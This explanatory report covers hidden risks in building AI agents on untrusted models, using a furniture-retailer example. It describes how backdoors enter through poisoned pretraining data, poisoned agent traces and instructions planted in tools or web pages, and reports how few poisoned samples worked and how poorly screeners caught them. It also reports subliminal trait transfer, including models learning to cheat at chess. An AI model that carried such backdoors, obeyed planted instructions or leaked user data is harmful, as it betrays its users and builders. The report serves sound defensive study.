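# Building AI agents on untrusted models and data: hidden risks, provenance and the verification of fine-tuned models

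## What does an agent inherit from the model it is built on?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by searching a website, running commands in a shell, or editing records in a company's software. Training a language model takes a great deal of money and hardware, so most people who build agents start from a *base model* that another organisation trained. They get it as a file of *weights*, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learned in training and that determine what it does. Many developers release *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run, but they usually don't publish the training data. The builder then *fine-tunes* the base model, training it further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task.

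Reuse of this kind is normal. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the public records of about 2.56 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of 3 February 2026. Among the models whose descent they could trace, they counted 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models and 270,177 *adapters*. An adapter, such as a LoRA, is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the base weights. There were about eight fine-tuned models and adapters for every base model.

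Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights, so the fine-tuned model can inherit the parent's weaknesses, but a weakness that first appears in the fine-tuned model does not affect the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes this point and cites a finding that hostile prompts optimised against a base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised against unrelated models did. An agent therefore inherits the abilities its builder wanted along with whatever else is in the weights, including things nobody has noticed yet.

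### One agent, from download to refund

A hypothetical furniture retailer wants an agent to answer customers' emails, look up orders and pay refunds. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) divides building such an agent into three steps: getting a base model, gathering data and fine-tuning. A real project also involves packaging and tools.

The retailer's engineer begins by downloading an open-weight model, which several people could already have changed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) considers a malicious developer, a rogue employee at an honest developer, and outsiders. An outsider might publish malicious text on websites from which developers gather training data, or upload a doctored copy of the weights under a name that looks genuine. The engineer can easily catch a doctored copy by comparing its hash (a short fingerprint of the file) with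 the hash of the original. This check can't detect the other kinds of tampering, because they affect the original weights.

The file may well come from a middleman, too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that three groups which mainly repackage other people's models, often by compressing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. Besides the weights, the download usually includes a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the layout the model takes as input. Changing only the template can alter what the model does, as *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes, so an engineer who checks only the weights will miss such a change.

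Next the retailer needs *traces*, which are recorded sequences of what an agent saw and did. For example, a customer asks where the sofa is, the agent looks up the order, and the agent replies. The retailer can buy traces from a vendor, take them from a public collection, or pay people to produce them. A cheaper option is to record a stronger model doing the work. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called *distillation*. A dishonest vendor could include a few traces that show the wrong action. This is *data poisoning*, which means placing examples in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its builder did not choose. Boisvert and colleagues describe a less obvious route. An attacker who controls a web page that the teacher reads while it collects traces can plant instructions there. If the teacher follows them, its bad action is recorded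 in the dataset, so the attacker needs no access to the dataset itself.

The retailer might then hand the fine-tuning to a contractor, who could use different data or a different base model from those agreed. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper written partly at Oxford University, notes that the model may already have passed its safety checks by this stage. If the retailer downloads a stranger's adapter instead of training its own, it takes on another set of weights with its own history. It may also *quantise* the finished model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Unless someone repeats the tests afterwards, the retailer will be using a slightly different model from the one tested.

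Last, the retailer connects the model to its order database, refund system and outgoing mail, and decides what the agent may do with each. The retailer has more control over this step than any other in the chain, but it still depends on other people's software packages.

The finished agent has a *lineage*, the chain of earlier models it descends from. It should also have a *provenance*, a record of where the weights and data came from and what people did to them.

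### Two behaviours in one set of weights

The worst thing that could arrive by any of these routes is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue, the *trigger*, appears in the input. (Other writers say "trojan" or "sleeper agent".) The definition that Boisvert and colleagues use is worth writing down, because the whole difficulty of testing follows from it. Call whatever the agent sees at a given moment $o$, for observation. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that takes an observation and yields an action, or strictly a probability for each possible action. With $t$ for the trigger, a backdoored agent follows

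$$\pi(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \text{ appears in } o\\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the normal policy, the one the retailer wanted, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the attacker's.

Now suppose the retailer tests the agent on a large batch of old customer emails, none of which contains $t$. The backdoored agent follows $\pi^{*}$ on every email, exactly as a clean agent with that policy would, so a perfect score is evidence only about $\pi^{*}$. A larger batch can help only if it contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one email in a million, a test of 10,000 emails has about a 1% chance of including it. If the attacker chose a trigger that no customer would ever type, the chance is zero however many emails the retailer tests. This is why *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes backdoors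 as surviving standard functional testing. The attacker also has a strong incentive to make $\pi^{*}$ good, since a model that does the job badly will not find buyers.

Real models follow the formula only approximately. A trained model may take the attacker's action on only some of the triggered inputs, and may also do so on text that merely resembles the trigger. Researchers therefore report an *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour occurs.

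### Why nobody can just read the weights

A worried buyer of ordinary software can read the program instead of testing it. People write source code for other people to read and edit, and a reviewer can connect a given line with what the program does. Even without the source, an analyst can take a finished program apart and work out what it does, as the security company Semgrep argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

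Weights don't allow this. They are a very long list of numbers, and Zingg and colleagues stress that there is no clear link in meaning between the numbers and the model's behaviour. There is no line containing an instruction such as "if the trigger appears, send the data". This opacity also hinders attackers a little, because they can't be sure in advance what their tampering will do. But they can keep trying until it works, and they know the trigger, while the retailer doesn't.

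The retailer can still run some checks. Anyone who has the weights can look for signs of tampering in their statistics or in the model's internal activity as it runs. Judging such a check requires both its *detection rate*, the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags. A scanner that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The retailer still has no way to go through the whole model and say what is in it, as a code reviewer can with a program.

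### What a tool call changes

A backdoor in a chatbot produces text, which can do real harm if it is faulty code or bad medical advice, but a person normally reads it before anything happens. An agent produces *tool calls*, each of which makes a tool carry out one action. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoor made the agent issue a call that leaked user data to an outside server. They suggest that where a company blocks such traffic, the same mechanism could delete data, change permissions, or send confidential material through a connector that the company had approved.

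The retailer may be able to recover a false refund and can restore a deleted order from a backup, but it cannot retrieve customers' addresses once they have left its systems.

A bad call can also be hard to recognise. Emailing an order history is correct when it goes to the customer who asked for it and a data breach when it goes to someone else, and the two calls may differ only in the address. The cause can also be much older than the call. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes a recurring gap between when an attacker plants something and when it takes effect, often in a different component. The retailer's logs might show an ordinary email followed by a strange refund, but they will not show the trace that the retailer bought the year before.

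### Thompson's compiler

Computer scientists encountered a version of this problem decades before language models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a printed Turing Award lecture, describes a backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code a machine runs.

Thompson's argument has three stages. First, a program can print an exact copy of its own source, including any amount of extra material. Second, compilers are often written in the language they compile, so each version compiles the source of the next, and the binary can pass on information that the source no longer contains. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer specifies in the compiler's source that a certain symbol stands for character number 11, then compiles it. The programmer can then delete the number from the source, because the new binary supplies it whenever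 it compiles the compiler again.

The last stage combines these. Thompson altered the compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that, so Thompson added a second alteration that put both back in whenever the compiler compiled itself. After one compilation, Thompson could restore the clean source. From then on, everyone who compiled the clean compiler and the clean login program got a login program with a secret password, though no source file showed it. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

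This was not a thought experiment. According to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that runs the original program, Thompson had finished it by June 1975, in 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. Another Unix group took the compiler, and noticed something wrong only because a bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself. (Weights would give no such clue. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the numbers and not how many there are.)

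Thompson's central point also applies to the furniture retailer. Its engineers can read every line of their own code and every trace they trained on, find nothing wrong, and still ship a backdoor that came with the base model. Thompson's backdoor had to copy itself into each new compiler because each one is built again from source. Fine-tuning starts from the inherited numbers and adjusts them, so a hidden behaviour can carry over without any special mechanism. However, it is not guaranteed to survive the adjustment, whereas Thompson's backdoor copied itself every time. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tests a Thompson-style attack on coding agents that rewrite themselves, where success also depended on things outside the attacker's control.

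Compilers, unlike models, have a remedy, which *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, producing a working compiler made without the suspect binary. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary bit for bit. If they match, the source accurately describes the binary, unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching backdoor. Developers have done this with a small C compiler called GNU Mes, using three versions of another compiler on three different systems, and got identical files each time. Wheeler notes that a match does not show that the compiler is harmless, only that a person can now find out by reading the source.

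The retailer cannot do the same with its base model. For most models, the developer has not published the training data. A few developers publish data, weights and code together, as Ai2 does for OLMo and the Swiss developers do for Apertus. Even then, Zingg and colleagues explain that training twice on the same data with the same code generally gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to retrain a model anyway. One substitute is an *attestation*, a signed statement, sometimes issued by secure hardware, that a particular computation took place. The retailer then has to trust the signer instead of the developer, and the signer may not be more trustworthy.

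The deeper problem is that even if retraining were free and exact, the retailer would still have to check the training data after finding a match. There is far too much of it for anyone to inspect closely enough to find a handful of poisoned documents. Wheeler's reviewer, by contrast, has to check source code, which people can read.

### Three meanings of "untrusted"

Wheeler calls a thing *trusted* if somebody relies on it, and *trustworthy* if there is evidence that it deserves that reliance. The retailer's base model is therefore trusted from the day it goes into service. People who call such a model "untrusted" mean that this evidence is lacking, and they may be referring to any of three situations.

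Someone in the chain may be **malicious** and plant a backdoor. In July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence that widely used open models had been deliberately poisoned.

An agent may inherit a flaw because someone was careless, even if nobody meant any harm. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) follows one model whose file format can allow hostile code to run when a program loads the file. Although this flaw was known, people had used the model in 82 applications on Hugging Face and fine-tuned it into 24 further models. The warning stayed with the original model and did not carry over to the applications or the new models.

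The model's history may also be **unknown**, which is by far the most common case. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for testing descent, cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Training data has also become harder to inspect. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Buyers seem aware of these gaps. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 78% said that their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, though with 18 respondents from 13 organisations, this is only an indication.

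The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better records would prevent most of the problems caused by ignorance and some of those caused by carelessness, but they would do little against a developer who plants a backdoor and accurately records everything else. A blank parent field means the retailer's engineer can't use the record to judge whether the model is bad, but it isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

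## How does hidden behaviour get into a model?

A model learns what to do from examples, so an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour usually tampers with the examples. A developer first *pretrains* a model on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the web, and then *post-trains* it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A builder such as the furniture retailer later fine-tunes it on traces, which often come from another model. Researchers have poisoned the data at each of these stages and measured the result, in models that they trained or fine-tuned for the purpose. Their experiments show how much poisoned data an attack needs and who could supply it, but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating such experiments as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

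### Poisoned pretraining data

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. A common recipe uses about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's weights, so a model with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion tokens. An attacker would have to supply 0.1% of that, which is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels.

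Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise.

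To measure gibberish they used *perplexity*, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

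The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack didn't work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

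The same pattern appeared in two further experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a trigger was present. They varied the clean data in this second experiment from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Adding more clean data is therefore not a reliable defence against a few poisoned examples.

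However, the number 250 comes from a backdoor that only made models produce gibberish, which is about the simplest thing a backdoor could do. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. To steal a customer's data, an agent has to pick the right tool and fill in the right details in the middle of some other job, and Souly and colleagues left open whether such complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish, and the backdoors did not persist when they put their poisoned models through post-training.

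*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) examines the harder question of whether poisoned pretraining data can produce an action that survives every later stage of an agent's training and then runs where the agent is deployed. It notes that the 250-document study and those closest to it all measured what chatbots write. The 250-document result can't answer the question about actions because it concerns only gibberish.

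An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers someone who can only post in public discussions on web pages. The poison had no trigger and favoured one of two rival names. In the smallest model tested, with 65 million weights, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised how often the model preferred the favoured name from 55.3% to 73.9%. Training the models to follow instructions shrank the gap between poisoned and clean models from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4. Larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, kept less than 15% of the effect. So poison from this source does affect the base model, but ordinary post-training removes much of the effect, at least for a mild preference in small models.

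### Poisoned agent traces

Fine-tuning datasets suit an attacker better than pretraining collections because they are far smaller and because their traces contain actions, so a poisoned trace can demonstrate the theft itself. Boisvert and colleagues tested this on two standard sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent uses a company's tools to handle a simulated customer's requests. They used its 115 retail test tasks, which closely resemble the furniture retailer's work. They also used a subset of 165 tasks from WebArena, in which an agent carries out tasks on websites. The poisoned traces paired a trigger with a tool call that leaked the user's data.

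For τ-Bench they started with 4,000 clean samples from a larger model's successful attempts and added poison in varying amounts. The effect appeared abruptly. With 40 poisoned samples, the fine-tuned agent never leaked data. With 80, its attack success rate was 1.02%, and with 100 it was 97.13%. On WebArena, with about 45,000 clean samples, the backdoor first appeared at 225 poisoned samples, and 454 gave a rate of 99.1%. (These figures come from version 3 of *Malice in Agentland*. The reference list of *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a fifth version, from August 2026.)

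Boisvert and colleagues say that their result echoes the one on pretraining. In both cases a few hundred poisoned examples were enough, but their experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, because the amount of clean data stayed the same within each benchmark. Both figures differed between benchmarks. The backdoor began to appear at 80 samples, or 2% of the clean data, on τ-Bench, and at 225 samples, or 0.5%, on WebArena. The tasks differ in too many other ways to derive a rule from this. Still, a vendor who supplied one in forty of a builder's training traces could have planted a working backdoor.

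Among four Qwen 2.5 models, the attack worked more often on the three larger ones than on the smallest. With 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench, its success rate was 47% for the model with 3 billion weights and over 99% for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The largest model also completed the most tasks, 52% compared with 33% for the smallest. A retailer choosing among the four on task performance would therefore pick a model in which the backdoor worked almost every time.

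The retailer would not notice a drop in quality either, because backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean traces. Nearly all the training data showed the job done properly, and even a poisoned trace could show the agent leaking the data and then finishing what the customer had asked for. Fine-tuning on this data therefore still taught the agent its job, and the agent looked much better than the model the builder had started with.

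### A trap for the teacher

In those experiments, the attacker supplied some of the traces directly. Boisvert and colleagues also tested an indirect route, *environment poisoning*, in which the attacker plants instructions for the teacher agent to read while it collects traces.

On τ-Bench, the planted text was in the output of a tool that appeared to keep compliance records. The teacher followed it often enough to produce 200 poisoned samples among 4,000. On WebArena, the text was hidden in web pages, and the traces had to pass two automatic checks. One language model inferred the agent's goal from its actions, and another kept only the traces that made sense for that goal. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples ended up in a dataset of about 54,000. The checks selected for competent work, so a trace that showed competent work but also contained a leak could pass.

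Boisvert and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller student models on these traces and tested them by showing them the same planted text. Agents are already prone to *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in something it reads, such as a web page or an email, so the students might have obeyed the planted text even without fine-tuning. To check, the researchers also showed the text to the student models before fine-tuning. The rate at which the models leaked data rose from 17% before fine-tuning to 100% afterwards on τ-Bench, and from 41% to 91.65% on WebArena.

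Training on the traces made the students much more obedient to the attacker's text. An ordinary prompt injection affects one session, but this weakness is in the weights, so it is present in every session. The evidence is harder to interpret than for direct poisoning, though. The trigger is itself an instruction, so the student is partly doing what it is told, as the starting rate of 41% shows. Part of the increase might also come from fine-tuning in general, since a model that has learned to use its tools well may follow any instruction more reliably, including a hostile one. Comparing the students with models fine-tuned on clean traces and shown the same text would separate the two effects.

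### How much screening caught

A careful builder would check the traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tested four *guardrail models*, language models trained to flag harmful content, on both kinds of poisoned data. The table gives each model's detection rate followed by its false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Screening model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
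|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0.0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

Only one of the sixteen results is any good. AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web samples from the environment attack and no harmless ones. Those samples contained the planted instructions in full, which gave a screener something to find. But removing everything it flagged would still leave more than 370 poisoned samples, and in the direct-poisoning experiment the backdoor had begun to appear at 225. (The two experiments used different triggers, so that threshold may not carry over exactly.)

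GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the next highest detection rate on τ-Bench, at 20.8%, but it also flagged half of the harmless data because it reacted to the addresses and card details common in retail conversations. The other two screeners flagged almost nothing. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that the planted instructions also worked on some of the screeners, since those screeners flagged data containing the instructions even less often than data without them.

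These are off-the-shelf tools, and a screener built for agent traces might do better. It would still need access to the customer's request, since a leak can look just like a legitimate call.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these attacks, the training data contains the bad behaviour somewhere, and a patient enough reader could find it. Distillation, however, can pass on a behaviour that no example shows. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) and gave a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026).

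In their best-known experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. They had this "teacher" model continue lists of numbers 30,000 times, threw out every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on those numbers and asked for its favourite animal in 50 wordings. It answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

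Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a teacher could pass on something more harmful than a taste for owls. Their teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on computer code with security holes. This training makes the model *misaligned*, which means it gives hostile or dangerous answers even to questions that have nothing to do with code. They had this model produce numbers and removed 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to innocuous questions almost 10% of the time. The original model never did, and students of teachers that weren't misaligned did so less than 1% of the time.

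The experiment closest to how people build models used worked solutions to school mathematics problems, written by a misaligned teacher model. Cloud and colleagues kept a solution only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning harmless, which removed 56% of them. The student model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of these recommended murder. The solutions contained nothing of the kind, so a builder who checked every one by hand would have found only correct arithmetic.

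Two results suggest that the numbers do not carry a liking for owls through a faint code that any model could read. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the model did not pick up the preference. The effect also mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which did pass preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that these two share the same starting weights.

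Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights would matter. The simplest case takes only a few lines. Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small training step on some task, to $\theta_0+\varepsilon d$. Here $d$ is the direction that improves the task fastest and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Now train the student to match the teacher's output on an unrelated input. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. To a good approximation, the teacher's output differs from the student's by $\varepsilon Jd$. One step of training to shrink the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $s=\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd$, and therefore

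$$s\cdot d=\varepsilon\,d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd=\varepsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the direction the teacher moved. Unless the product is exactly zero, the student gets slightly better at the teacher's task, even though its training input was unrelated to that task. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$, so the two matrices don't combine into a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

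The theorem covers a single small training step, while real fine-tuning takes many. But Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs with no meaning and trained a student to match only those outputs, on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights or had first learned to behave like that initial network.

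### Later tests of subliminal learning

Other groups have since repeated the experiment, with uneven results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. For some animals, including dogs and elephants, the effect reversed, and the student named them less often. Nobody yet knows why Ministral was almost immune, but the answer might suggest a defence.

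There is now some dispute over whether teacher and student need the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran a very large number of trials with small research models and found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. Among Pythia models with 160 million weights, when teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% of students exceeded every control student,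 with a median gain of 0.8 points.

The results differ when the student sees more than the teacher's text. In one common form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models this way in 26 of 30 pairs, and students related to their teacher had no consistent advantage. Whether this counts as subliminal is debatable, because the probabilities include those for animal names even where no animal appears in the text. Leaving those names out of a version of the training greatly reduced the effect.

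These preferences have no trigger, so they are not backdoors. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way. This is harder because the student must learn both a behaviour and the condition for it. In their harmless test case, the teacher answered in French if the prompt mentioned a woman's name. They trained students, built on the same base model, only on number sequences from the teacher. When a prompt included a woman's name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. They never did so on other prompts. In another experiment, the numbers came from a teacher that cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

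Dubiński and colleagues present this as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how often it happens in practice. The main French result relied on the teacher's probabilities. Students trained only on the numbers needed a training set 50 times larger, at 4.5 million sequences, and reached a final rate of 8.5%. The researchers also used a training setting that strengthens the effect and that developers don't normally use. A related skill, counting letters, did not pass to a student built on a different base model.

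For the furniture retailer, this suggests that copying a stranger's model is riskiest when the two models are closely related. If the retailer records the written answers of a commercial model from another family, subliminal transfer through unrelated data should be weak. Text from another family can still be unsafe, however. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden sentiments passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. Which of the two matters may therefore depend on the kind of behaviour, and no one has a general rule.

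### What access an attacker needs

Poisoning pretraining data requires the least access. Anyone can publish a web page or post a comment, and the attacker doesn't need to know who will train on it. But the attacker has almost no control over the outcome. The developer may filter the text out, post-training may erase its effect, and the attacker may wait a year or more to learn whether it worked.

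An outsider can also carry out environment poisoning without seeing the dataset or the weights, but the attack requires narrower conditions. The attacker must control a page or tool that someone's teacher agent will use while collecting traces, and must guess how that agent will react. The agent then has to follow the attacker's instructions, and the resulting trace has to pass any quality checks.

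To poison traces directly, an attacker has to be a supplier or be able to alter what a supplier delivers. The attacker could be a data vendor, a contributor to a public collection or a contractor's employee. Knowing which tool calls the builder's software accepts also helps, because the agent can't learn to make a call that doesn't run. Boisvert and colleagues point out that the formats for these calls are often standard or public. With direct poisoning, 100 samples were enough for a reliable backdoor on τ-Bench, and 454 were enough on WebArena.

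The publisher of a base model has the most control. Matsuoka notes that the original developer decides on the training, testing and records, but that people who later make adapters, merge models or compress them can also plant hidden behaviour. They can all test the backdoor before they release the file, which someone posting comments on the web can't do. Boisvert and colleagues also tried this route, and their backdoor survived fine-tuning on clean data. The hard part for the publisher is getting people to download the model, which takes a reputation or a convincing imitation of someone else's.

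To use subliminal learning, an attacker would have to control the teacher model, and the attack would work best if the student came from the same base model. Subliminal learning can also happen without an attacker. A company that trains each new version of its model on the previous version's output can pass on an unnoticed fault through data that contains no sign of it.

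## What does fine-tuning remove, keep and add?

A builder who has downloaded a stranger's model may expect that fine-tuning it on clean data will make it safe. The furniture retailer, for example, has read all its own traces and knows that they show only proper refunds and honest replies. It might hope that training the model on thousands of them will leave little of the stranger's influence.

The mathematics of fine-tuning gives a reason to doubt this. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a *loss*, which measures how improbable the model finds the actions in the traces. For $n$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and an action $a_i$, the loss is

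$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i).$$

If none of the observations contains the trigger, only the normal policy $\pi^{*}$ affects this sum. The loss would be the same whatever the attacker's policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ was, so minimizing it doesn't directly favor removing or keeping the backdoor. Training may still damage the backdoor by accident, because both policies depend on the same weights. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

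### Backdoors after clean fine-tuning

Boisvert and colleagues ran this experiment on agents. They made compromised base models by poisoning 50% of the training data for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting builder would. For τ-Bench, they had planted the backdoor in retail tasks, and the clean data consisted of 70 airline customer service samples plus 930, 1,930 or 4,930 general examples of tool use. For WebArena, they used the same collection of web traces as before, without the poison. The WebArena data ought to be effective against the backdoor, because it shows the right actions in the setting where the model learned the wrong one.

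The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, and the agents got better at their tasks at first. Training an adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean samples, instead of changing all the weights, left the τ-Bench backdoor working every time.

The experiment has some limits. The starting models were far more heavily poisoned than an attacker would need, which may have made the backdoor unusually durable. On τ-Bench, the full fine-tuning on clean data used a learning rate (the size of each training step) one-tenth of that used to plant the backdoor, so it may have changed the weights too little to remove the backdoor. The τ-Bench test had only 25 tasks, which the researchers ran three times. All the training taught the models to imitate examples, but many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Boisvert and colleagues expect that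 rewarding completed tasks would not remove the backdoor, because a backdoored agent also completes its tasks, but they did not test this.

Their result agrees with a well-known earlier one. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write a hostile sentence or insecure code when a trigger appeared. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, possibly because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

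Other backdoors have proved fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted simple backdoors in small models that classified text as positive or negative. After clean fine-tuning, persistence fell to 0% in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining also disappeared in post-training.

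Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning probably depends on how strongly the attacker trained it and how far the later training moved the weights, though these experiments differ in too many ways to separate the two effects. An attacker can test in advance whether a backdoor survives typical fine-tuning, but the retailer can't run the same test afterwards because it doesn't have the trigger.

### A detector that flagged almost everything

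Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the surviving backdoors with a method called Watch the Weights. It begins by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

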